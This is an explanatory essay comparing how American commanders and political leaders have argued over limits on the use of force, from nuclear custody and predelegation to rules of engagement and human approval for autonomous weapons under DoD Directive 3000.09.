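# Commanders, hawkish politicians and human control of weapons: the record since 1945 and what it suggests for military AI

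## Commanders, hawks and the limits they argue over

In a democracy, civilians decide whether the armed forces fight, and professional officers run the fighting. Both groups have some claim to many of the decisions in between. Since 1945 American presidents, defense secretaries and generals have argued over who may release a nuclear weapon, which targets a pilot may bomb, when a drone may fire and what a soldier must see before shooting. The newest argument is about artificial intelligence, both in software that picks out targets for people and in weapons that can pick out and attack targets themselves.

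Where hawkish politicians and professional officers stand in these disputes depends a good deal on the people and the restrictions involved, though a common view is that the politicians want fewer restrictions and the officers want to keep a person in charge of the decision to kill.

### Officers and political leaders

An operational commander is a uniformed officer who directs forces in operations and answers for what they do. In the United States, the clearest examples are the four-star officers who lead the combatant commands, such as Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Orders pass from the president to the secretary of defense and then to these officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command of the military. Under the U.S. Code, each is responsible to the president and the secretary for carrying out the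 command's missions.

Many senior officers are not operational commanders. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president and may pass orders along, but does not command any forces. The service chiefs help run departments that train and equip forces for others to use. These officers and retired generals can give a professional opinion on autonomous weapons, but they would not have to give the order to use them or answer for the result.

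This division of labor is a compromise. After the Second World War, President Truman and others wanted the services to work together more closely, while critics feared that a merged military would be too strong for civilians to control. The Joint Chiefs therefore became advisers without command authority. The failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the Marines' deployment to Beirut in 1983 exposed confusion about who was in charge, and Congress established the present chain of command in 1986. The Congressional Research Service traces the system partly to a tension between civilian control and officers' operational freedom, which was also the subject of most later quarrels.

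An elected hawk is an elected politician who favors readier use of force with fewer restrictions. In the American chain of command, only the president can be one. Senators and representatives are outside the chain, although Congress declares war, makes rules for the forces and sets their budgets. The secretary of defense holds the only other civilian position in the chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021), but is appointed. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president must choose the secretary from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. Former officers are ineligible until seven years after leaving active duty in the regular forces, or ten years for former generals and admirals.

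Defense secretaries are appointed, so a general's quarrel with one is not a quarrel with an elected hawk. The evidence allows a comparison only between officers and the political leadership, meaning the president and the appointees who carry out the president's policy. These two groups are not independent. The president also appoints the combatant commanders, and a serving officer who disagrees with the policy has good reasons to keep quiet about it in public.

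### Who writes the rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where, against whom and with what force troops may act. Some of these limits come from the laws of war, and the rest come from politics and tactics. A president may put a lawful target off limits to avoid widening a war, or forbid a lawful weapon because of how its use would look abroad. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the Army lawyers' operational law handbook, gives both reasons and adds that commanders are ultimately responsible for the rules, even though military lawyers do much of the drafting.

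The Standing Rules of Engagement are the baseline for American forces. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy of the 2005 edition, which Army lawyers still treated as current in 2020. The secretary of defense approves these rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them. Commanders at every level then write rules for their own missions. The standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has reserved or restricted it. No rule takes away a commander's right and duty to defend the unit.

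Commanders can tighten the rules more easily than they can loosen them. Any commander may tighten rules that the secretary has approved, but must notify the secretary. If a weapon or tactic needs special permission, the president, the secretary or a combatant commander must give it. The measures open to more junior commanders are all restrictive, according to *Rules of Engagement*.

A cautious politician or a colonel may have written a tight rule, but someone near the top has usually signed a loosened one, even when officers in the field pressed for it. Counting signatures in the historical record would therefore make politicians look more permissive, and officers more restrictive, than they were.

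### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and shooting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act alone while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon acts without supervision.

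An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A weapon that a supervisor can stop still counts, because it would fire if the supervisor did nothing.

That definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not use the phrase "human in the loop". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but many need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

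The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons quotes a 2018 government paper as saying that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of war. Judgment here covers the broader choice of how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than hands-on control, and a commander can make that choice well before anything fires. American diplomats defended this distinction at United Nations talks in March 2026, where they refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

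The Congressional Research Service equates "human in the loop" with the directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. But a strict human-in-the-loop rule would require separate approval for each engagement, while the directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so one choice can cover a dozen vehicles. A model of tank is too broad to count as a group.

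According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field. Removing the human from the loop in such a weapon would require an order but no new hardware.

This wording may change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. As far as public records show, the 2023 text was still the latest published version at the start of December.

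A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the order to fire to a person. The weapon fired may be an ordinary howitzer. KBSI's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* describes a case study in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. The directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so decision-support software on its own may fall outside it.

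A person formally approves every shot in such a setup, but may do so with little scrutiny. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, and time pressure makes checking harder. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the result may be "technology driving human decision-making rather than enabling it".

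### Limits on the commander and limits on the weapon

A limit on the commander is a restriction that political leaders place on what officers may decide, such as requiring approval from the capital for certain targets. A limit on the weapon restricts what it may do without a person's approval. In public argument, people call both "restraint" and switch between the two meanings without noticing.

A colonel who hates having to ask Washington before hitting a bridge may also insist that no drone hit a bridge without the colonel's approval. These positions are consistent because the colonel wants to make the decision in both cases.

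Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) covers a May 2026 speech in which Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations, gave the usual reasons for limiting the weapon. Bradley argued that whoever decides to use lethal violence must be able to trust that it will stay within the law of armed conflict, and that machines "can't be held accountable". He therefore wanted there always to be "a human in the loop". These reasons don't support more supervision from the White House. If anything, an officer who expects to take the blame for a decision has a reason to keep it from both machines and politicians.

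The two kinds of limit overlap when political leaders order that a certain weapon must always wait for human approval. The order limits the weapon, but it also stops the commander from choosing to let it run by itself. The directive already has this effect, because combatant commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside its approved category without new permission. An officer could therefore routinely keep a person in the loop and still resent a rule that requires it.

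### A drone finds a truck

Suppose an armed drone is patrolling near a front line and a truck comes into view under some trees.

First, image software or an analyst watching the video detects the shape. Then software or a person must identify it as a military truck or a farmer's and, if it is military, work out whose it is. Software can do both jobs without making the drone an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator decides which target to attack. But a mistaken identification carries through every later step. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a Pentagon targeting manual, according to which carelessness at this stage can lead to "negative strategic repercussions"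 for the United States and its allies.

The attack must then be checked against the law of armed conflict, which requires that the truck be a military objective, that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain, and that the attackers take precautions. It must also comply with the rules of engagement. If a competent authority has declared the truck's owners a hostile force, troops may attack them for belonging to it. Otherwise, troops must wait until the people in the truck do something hostile or show that they are about to. The commander makes the decision and can get advice from a military lawyer.

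The authority to approve a strike may belong to the drone's crew, a battalion commander, a combatant commander or the president. If the truck is parked just across a border, the rules may limit the commander on the spot by reserving the decision for leaders in the capital, and the truck may drive off while the commander waits.

The last step is firing, which is where a limit on the weapon takes effect. Either a person releases the missile or the drone does it unaided. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, a person who must approve at the last moment can see it and call off the attack. If the approval came an hour earlier and covered any military truck in the area, only the drone's software could notice the bus. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, a drone that needs a person's approval has to hold fire, while an autonomous one can still attack. The Congressional Research Service gives this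 ability to work without communications as the main military attraction of autonomous weapons.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or an analyst | Software | Software |
| Identification | Software proposes, a person confirms | Software, with a person watching | Software |
| Legal check | Commander, with a lawyer's advice, for this truck | Commander, in advance, for a type of target and an area | Commander, in advance, for a type of target and an area |
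| Approval | Whoever the rules name, for this truck | Given in advance with the mission | Given in advance with the mission |
| Firing | Only after a person agrees | The drone, unless a person stops it | The drone |

Political leaders can change either limit without changing the other. They could let the battalion commander decide whether to strike trucks across the border and still require that a person approve each missile. Or they could have the president approve the patrol's area and hours, then let the drone choose which trucks to strike. Political leaders would then keep firm control of the war, but the battalion commander would have hardly any say in who dies. An officer like the colonel above would probably like that arrangement least.

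### The claim to test

The common view breaks into three parts:

1. Elected hawks want fewer limits on the use of force than commanders do.
2. Commanders want a person to approve lethal force.
3. The difference affects how armed forces adopt AI.

The first two could both be true without the two groups disagreeing, because a hawk may want fewer limits on commanders while the commanders want limits on weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, an appointee, promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at the March 2026 briefing discussed in *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*. That spring he also told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, ABC 17 News reported. His promise was about limits on commanders. When he testified about weapons, he gave the department's account of how they work now, without committing anyone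 to keep them that way. Evidence for the first part of the claim therefore has to be sorted by the kind of limit the hawk wanted to remove.

Elected politicians do not all agree either. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was worried a hasty revision of the directive might limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would require human supervision of these weapons and a way to stop them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

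There are many quotations for the second part. Bradley is one example, and Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, reports the same view from other commanders. (The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) Such statements are weak evidence, since an officer risks little by making them when the secretary is telling the Senate much the same thing. It would be stronger evidence if an officer had objected to a weapon in private, or had kept a person in the loop where the rules did not require one. It also matters what the officer means by approval. Approving a two-hour patrol by an autonomous drone may count as "appropriate" human judgment, but it gives a person much less control than approving each shot.

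The third part of the claim is the hardest to support, because officers' preferences may not matter much. If an enemy jams every radio link, a force whose officers strongly want a human in the loop may field autonomous drones just as soon as a force whose officers never cared. Supporting the claim requires cases in which the threat was similar but officers' views differed, and that difference led to different weapons or different rules for using them.

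## Research on soldiers, politicians and the use of force

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether soldiers are more cautious than politicians. Their work mostly addresses the first part of the claim, that elected hawks want fewer limits on force than commanders do, and only partly supports it. American officers have tended to be more reluctant than civilians to start using force, but to want fewer restrictions on it once fighting has begun.

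### The cautious officer

The idea that military officers are reluctant to go to war goes back to Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), a founding work on how democracies control their armed forces. Huntington argued that officers judge a foreign country by what its forces could do, whatever its government seems to intend. They therefore see many threats and ask for more weapons and preparation, but not for more wars. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) quotes his line "The military man rarely favors war." His examples include the German generals of the early Nazi period, who wanted to build up their forces slowly and sometimes discouraged Hitler's adventures, until Hitler replaced them.

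The sociologist Morris Janowitz came to a similar view in 1960 after surveying American officers. One officer attributed the caution to recent combat and the "intimate knowledge of the horrors of modern warfare" it brought. Horowitz and Stam add less noble reasons. Soldiers risk their own lives, a failed operation can end a senior officer's career, and officers often think civilians have no idea of the toll a war will take.

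Other scholars expect the opposite. A military career trains people in violence and may teach them to see it as a workable solution to political problems, until they stop looking for others. Armed forces may also have their own interests in a war.

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crisis* (Betts 1991, first published in 1977) checks the argument against the American record. It covers twenty decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, in crises that include Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Horowitz and Stam reviewed the cases in the book's appendix and found that senior officers had been no keener than their civilian counterparts to deploy forces or go to war, but were keener to escalate once a war had started.

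That count leaves out commanders in the field, so it describes the officers who advised on wars better than those who ran them. A commander whose troops are already in a crisis may see it quite differently from a chief of staff in Washington.

### Veterans in the cabinet and Congress

Case studies depend on what people said in meetings. In *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, Gelpi and Feaver (2002) instead tried to measure how military experience affected what the United States did. Using the country's militarized disputes from 1816 to 1992, they tested whether the share of veterans in the executive branch and the legislature predicted whether the United States would start a dispute and how much force it would use in one. A militarized dispute is a confrontation in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

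When more veterans held office, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but tended to use more force once a dispute had begun. In a later summary, *Hagel and the Veteran Effect*, Feaver and Gelpi (2013) describe both effects as substantial, even after accounting for the usual predictors of conflict.

The share of veterans in Congress has changed enough over time for researchers to look for its effects. Veterans held about 70 percent of the seats for most of the Cold War and 80 percent at the peak in 1977, according to Good Authority's *Does it matter that so few congressmen are veterans?*, but by 2013 only about one House member in five had been on active duty. However, the share changes slowly and rises after big wars. A Congress full of veterans therefore usually also remembers a recent big war, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effects of the two.

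In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a research group in North Carolina, surveyed officers, prominent civilians and the general public, and Feaver and Gelpi built much of their book *Choosing Your Battles* on the answers. Civilian elites who had never served were five times as likely as the officers to call it "very important" to use the military for humanitarian needs abroad. The institute also asked whether force should be used in steps, with constraints to lower the risk of escalation, or decisively, to win outright. Civilian elites who had never served leaned much further toward constraints, while the officers and the elite veterans preferred decisive force. The officers favored few wars but a lot of force in each, which Feaver and Gelpi identify with the doctrine named after General Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs during the 1991 Gulf War.

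These results warrant some caution. The officers surveyed were promising but mid-career, years away from a major command, and a veteran in Congress may have been a conscripted private. The political scientist William Bianco found that being a veteran made only a minor difference to how members of Congress voted. Good Authority notes that the gaps between veterans and others are consistent but not very large in any of the studies.

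Some findings also differ on whether veterans favor limits. Geoffrey Wallace, another political scientist, found in a survey experiment that veterans were more likely than civilians without a military background to support torture, and that telling veterans it violated international law did not change their views. But a researcher who studied House votes on Iraq and Afghanistan from 2003 to 2012 reported at Good Authority that Congress was better able to constrain a president's use of force when enough of its members were veterans. Both results can be true, since a veteran might distrust a president's war and still dislike rules about how to fight it, but they make it risky to generalize about "the military mind."

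### Soldiers with nobody over them

All of this evidence is American, and American officers work for civilians who can fire them. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) compared countries and found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start conflicts than states under civilian control. In a case that fits this finding, General Leopoldo Galtieri took over Argentina's ruling junta in December 1981 and invaded the Falkland Islands less than four months later.

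Sechser suggests that officers' caution may come from civilian oversight. Officers may have strong reasons to promote the use of force but hold back because civilian leaders can punish them for a botched operation. In that case, their caution should fade if civilians stop punishing mistakes.

The comparison is an imperfect test of how officers differ from politicians. A general who seizes power in a coup is hardly a typical general, and countries with dangerous neighbors may be more likely both to come under military rule and to fight. Sechser's result therefore does not refute the American findings, but it makes them harder to explain by the character of soldiers.

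Horowitz and Stam thought both schools had made the same mistake of treating all military service as one thing. Someone who spent two years in uniform at a quiet base becomes comfortable with armed force but never sees what it does. They gathered the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and defined combat as any deployment to a zone where the enemy might have killed the future leader. Then they estimated how likely each kind of leader was to start a militarized dispute in a given year.

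| Leader's background | Estimated yearly probability of starting a dispute |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Service with combat | 13% |
| Service without combat | 18% |

Military service without combat raised the probability by 55 percent compared with no service. Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush both served without seeing combat, although the label critics gave Bush, "chicken hawk", suggests a pure civilian. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) reports the same pattern and finds that leaders with this background are among the most conflict-prone in the world. *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review of the book in War on the Rocks, compares its predictions to weather forecasts, which are useful on average but uncertain on any one day.

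The finding supports the American argument less than it appears to. When Horowitz and Stam let the effect vary with the type of government, military service without combat raised the yearly probability of a dispute by about 15 percentage points in the harshest autocracies. Everywhere else, the increase was about one point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Combat experience was also associated with a higher probability of disputes in those autocracies, by about eight points, but not elsewhere.

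Their explanation rests partly on which veterans reach high office. American voters chose Dwight Eisenhower, a general who regarded war as a last resort, while more aggressive generals such as Douglas MacArthur and Curtis LeMay never became president. If democracies filter out the more aggressive veterans, then those in Gelpi and Feaver's data are also less aggressive than veterans in general, and their caution may be a poor guide to a four-star officer who never faced an election. The effect of military experience on politicians is still unsettled, and *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) calls it "a central puzzle" of the field.

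### The officer who wants fewer limits

The officers in the American studies doubt the case for a war but, if it comes anyway, want to fight it with few restrictions. Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel, noted this in his review of *Choosing Your Battles* for the Independent Institute. Hawkish civilians, once they had decided to intervene, were more willing than officers to limit the fighting, while the otherwise dovish soldiers wanted to go all out and finish quickly. The common view that officers are the ones who hold out for restraint therefore seems to be backwards when it comes to how wars are fought.

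Some of the conflict comes from which civilians the surveys reached. In the late 1990s, the typical civilian who favored using force wanted to send troops to places like Kosovo and Haiti for humanitarian reasons and under tight restrictions. The book uses Madeleine Albright, President Clinton's secretary of state, to represent this group. Civilians like her meet only half the definition of an elected hawk, who favors using force and also wants fewer restrictions on it. A finding that they support restrictions therefore does not show that elected hawks do. The research has not compared elected hawks with commanders as separate groups.

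The rest comes from the kind of limit the officers had in mind. When they said in the survey that they preferred decisive force, they were objecting to limits on the commander, such as a gradual bombing campaign that someone in Washington can slow down or stop. Nobody asked them whether a missile should choose its own target, and an officer who wants fewer limits on commanders may not want that, as with the colonel and the bridge. Researchers have since polled officers about AI weapons and run experiments on drones and public support for force, but the older studies barely cover the second part of the claim, about human approval of lethal force.

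### Who watches whom

Without direct evidence on that point, the next best thing is to look at each side's incentives. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), treats the relationship between politicians and the military as one between a principal and an agent. The principal gives a job to an expert, the agent, and then has trouble telling whether it is being done as asked, as a homeowner might with a builder. In Feaver's theory, military obedience depends on how likely officers think civilians are to catch and punish misbehavior.

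*More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) describes agents as "working" when they do the job by the principal's criteria and "shirking" when they follow their own preferences, even if that takes enormous effort. A general who bombs harder than the president wanted is therefore shirking. Politicians reward working with more autonomy and punish shirking by taking autonomy away.

The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that, according to the theory, how closely politicians monitor the military depends on how difficult monitoring is. Better communications have made it easier. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as officers see their autonomy disappearing, they will bargain more, if only tacitly, over how many resources the president commits to a crisis.

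American officers also answer to both the president and Congress, which share control of the military. Harnly studied three Air Force cases and found that the service did not reliably gain freedom by playing one against the other, although scholars had expected the services to do so. When the Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack planes to save money, President Obama backed the plan, but Congress outlawed it. Harnly also found that the Air Force did not always want more autonomy.

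A commander is the president's agent and also the principal of every crew and battalion below, who may misread orders or have ideas of their own. The commander can train, promote or court-martial those people, but can't do any of this to a missile. Feaver's theory extends easily to machines, although it was not about them. If an agent cannot be punished, it can be controlled only by testing it beforehand and watching it closely. Admiral Bradley's complaint that machines cannot be held accountable is close to this argument.

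### What each side stands to lose

The most obvious difference between commanders and politicians is in how they can be blamed. If a strike kills the wrong people, the politician can dismiss the commander, but not the other way round. In Feaver's theory, the threat of dismissal is the main way to control officers. It does not always make them careful, though, because a commander who expects to lose the job anyway may gamble on a bold attack.

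Commanders also face more legal risk than politicians. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and did nothing. The rule can apply to civilian superiors too, but it is far easier to court-martial an officer than to prosecute a president.

Danger to their own troops pushes commanders to act quickly, an incentive that people who hold the common view most often overlook. An officer whose soldiers are under fire may accept a higher risk of hitting the wrong target if waiting for approval will get some of those soldiers killed.

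Commanders also want control of their subordinates because a weapon that attacks the wrong convoy can ruin a plan, even if the attack is legal. Politicians want control to keep a small war from becoming a big one, and they can get much of it by restricting the commander, whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

Officers also know more about how equipment fails, because they have used equipment that broke or misidentified objects, while politicians have mostly seen it in briefings. This should make officers more suspicious of a new weapon, although an officer who has watched exhausted people misidentify targets may be more willing to trust software.

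Finally, unlike officers, politicians can lose votes over the use of force. The Dutch government resigned in 2002 after a report on the failure of Dutch troops to protect Srebrenica, in Bosnia, seven years earlier. Fear of losing office seems to make leaders careful. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans (2003) studied leaders from 1919 to 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing power were less likely to start an international crisis. But voters also punish defeat. Feaver and Gelpi argued that the American public can tolerate casualties but turns against a war when it seems to be failing, though Bacevich, writing for the Independent Institute, thought they had underrated the public's dislike of casualties. A politician who thinks faster weapons will win the war therefore has an electoral reason to want them.

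### When is speed worth the risk?

A single inequality can hold all of these incentives. An actor drops human approval when

V > Δp × C

Here V is the value of the extra speed to that actor, Δp is the added chance of a wrong engagement if no person approves it, and C is the harm to that actor from a wrong engagement. Danger to the troops and fear of defeat raise V. Blame, legal responsibility, loss of control and punishment by voters raise C. Knowledge of failures changes the actor's estimate of Δp.

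The numbers in this version of the drone and truck example are invented, and the points measure only how much an outcome matters to one person. Suppose that letting the drone fire by itself adds two wrong engagements in every hundred, so Δp is 0.02, and that the extra speed is worth 5 points to both the politician and the commander. The politician loses 100 points for a wrong engagement, and the commander, whose career it may end, loses 400.

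The politician and the commander agree about the drone and the value of speed, but disagree about whether to require human approval. The politician drops the requirement because 5 is more than 0.02 × 100, which is 2, while the commander keeps it because 5 is less than 0.02 × 400, which is 8.

| Case (invented numbers) | Actor | V | Δp | C | Δp × C | Human approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
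| Truck | Politician | 5 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | Drops it |
| Truck | Commander | 5 | 0.02 | 400 | 8 | Keeps it |
| Missile about to hit a ship | Politician | 500 | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | Drops it |
| Missile about to hit a ship | Commander | 1,000 | 0.20 | 400 | 80 | Drops it |

Dividing V by C gives the added chance of error at which each of them would switch. The politician accepts the drone if that chance is below 5 percent, and the commander only if it is below 1.25 percent. They would disagree only about drones that fall between those two limits.

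The two actors agree on letting a ship's automatic defense fire at an incoming missile without human approval. The ship may have only seconds to shoot the missile down, and it will be lost if a person takes too long to approve the shot. In the table, the defensive weapon is ten times as error-prone as the drone, but both actors still favor letting it fire by a wide margin. An officer who insists on human approval for attacks on trucks but turns on an automatic defense at sea is therefore being consistent.

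Small changes reverse the example. If the truck is carrying a rocket launcher and the commander's soldiers are within range, speed might be worth 20 points to the commander, who would then drop approval because 20 is more than 8. If an election is a month away and a dead family would be on every front page, the politician might count a wrong strike as a loss of 600 points and insist on human approval because 12 is more than 5. The common view that commanders are more careful holds only if C, or their estimate of Δp, is higher for commanders in most of the situations where armed forces would use these weapons, and that needs to be checked.

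The inequality is also incomplete. If software makes fewer mistakes than a tired operator, Δp is negative, and a rational actor would drop human approval even if speed had no value. The inequality also uses the same penalty for a wrong engagement whether a person or a machine fired. In practice, a commander may suffer more for a machine's mistake than for a lieutenant's, because the lieutenant can be blamed. That gives the commander a reason to keep a person in the loop even if that person approves every engagement.

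### The right to be wrong

Feaver argues that elected leaders have a right to be wrong, even if the commander knows the weapon better and has more to lose. The public can vote leaders out, so they get to choose which risks the country runs, including against good professional advice. Officers may argue with them beforehand but then have to carry out the decision. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) still treats this as the main rule for a democracy, but concedes that thirty years of American experience have shown how much strain it puts on military professionalism.

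Officers have accepted civilian control more readily than the public has. In the Triangle Institute's survey, about 8 percent of officers thought that high-ranking officers should have the final say on whether to use force, compared with 44 percent of the public.

The rule gets harder to follow when the stakes are high, as they were in Iraq in the winter of 2006 to 2007. President George W. Bush wanted to send more troops, a reinforcement that became known as the surge, and the key commanders recommended against it. Betts's cases would suggest the reverse for a war already in progress. Bush overruled the commanders. In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) points out that deferring to them would have meant no surge, but that simply giving the order might have set off a revolt of the generals and lost Bush the political support the plan needed. Bush took a middle course, which in Feaver's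 judgment worked better than either extreme.

By the same reasoning, a president may order the armed forces to field a weapon that fires without human approval, even if most commanders think it is a mistake. But the president has no right to give unlawful orders. A commander who believes the weapon cannot tell a military truck from a school bus has a legal objection as well as a professional one. The president's lawyers may well answer that the weapon distinguishes well enough to be lawful, and that the commander only disagrees about how likely it is to make a mistake.

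## Nuclear release and bombing targets, 1945 to 1968

In two early disputes, one over nuclear weapons and the other over which targets pilots could bomb in North Vietnam, senior American officers wanted more freedom to act than presidents would give them. Both times, the officers found allies in Congress.

### Who keeps the bombs

The nuclear dispute began over who should store the bombs. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, made and stored the country's atomic bombs. The president could order the commission to hand bombs over to the military, and service leaders soon began asking him to do so.

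In May 1948, General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the armed forces' atomic weapons project, made their case for taking custody of the bombs. He said the bombs had to be ready in an emergency and under a single military command, and that the people who would use them in battle needed practice in assembling and repairing them. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, published in 1978 by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), quotes a warning from the memorandum Nichols was asked to draft that where "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", someone might fail to act out of confusion. The day before Nichols spoke, Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had argued for leaving custody with civilians because the bombs were complex and he did not think the military could become skilled enough to improve them.

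That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. In July Defense Secretary James Forrestal, a civilian whom Truman had appointed, sided with the services and the Joint Chiefs and asked the president to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused and said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities".

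Civilian custody was already limited in practice. By 1950 the commission had 11 people at one storage site, code-named Baker, where the armed forces had about 500. After the Korean War began, Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts of bombs overseas, and later gave it a small number of nuclear weapons. By 1959 the Defense Department had custody of every weapon at the services' own storage sites. A civilian agency could look after the roughly 13 bombs the country had in April 1947 far more easily than the thousands it had later.

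### Permission given in advance

Officers with custody of a nuclear bomb still needed authority to use it. In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower began granting that authority in advance for some emergencies, a practice called predelegation. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that got the documents declassified, he started with the air defense of the United States and later supported broader instructions covering other kinds of attack. The group's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of instructions for a rapid nuclear response to late 1959.

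*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) quotes the central condition, that commanders could use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time for "a specific decision by the President" or a successor. A February 1957 draft, summarized in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb), allowed them to use only as many weapons as necessary and only against military targets, and required an immediate report to the president. The declassified parts of *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the head of the bomber force, Strategic Air Command, give two conditions: a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States and no way to reach the Joint Chiefs.

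Up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, according to Feaver and Geers. It went well beyond shooting down bombers. One plan, Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended instructions that would let commanders respond against just one of the two countries and would rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

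General Curtis LeMay, then the head of Strategic Air Command, had argued since 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Eisenhower, a former general himself, agreed only reluctantly. He wrote parts of the instructions and told his defense secretary to brief the commanders so that they all understood them the same way. At a meeting in June 1958 he recalled Clausewitz's point that war is a political act, and said "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control".

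That summer Eisenhower also overruled some of his commanders and ordered them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait, according to The New York Sun's *Eisenhower Opposed Using Nuclear Weapons*. He delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons only for emergencies in which he could not make it himself.

An officer might read such permission loosely. In 1957, LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike on his own judgment. The later instructions did not cover such a strike because they required a confirmed attack.

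### Always and never

Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the "always/never" problem. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, even just after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without such an order. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. Feaver and Geers add that Americans wanted tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over any others, which made a compromise even harder.

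Predelegation favors "always", because a commander can still fire if Washington is destroyed. But that commander must already hold everything needed to give a valid launch order. Only the commander's integrity then prevents an unauthorized order that would look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

Feaver and Geers find the case for advance permission much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. These weapons are useful for only a few minutes and would mostly explode over the United States and Canada, so a mistake would be less likely to start a wider war. The same shortage of time is a reason to let a warship's defenses fire automatically.

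### Locks for NATO's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock meant to prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The idea came from Congress. In late 1960 a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses, toured NATO bases in Europe. American law barred foreign forces from possessing American nuclear weapons, but the group found complete weapons aboard allied aircraft on alert, with American custodians nearby. For some missiles, an American officer and an allied officer each held a launch key, so American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key, in the words of the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The committee told the president that the Defense Department was breaching the intent of the law and had kept Congress uninformed.

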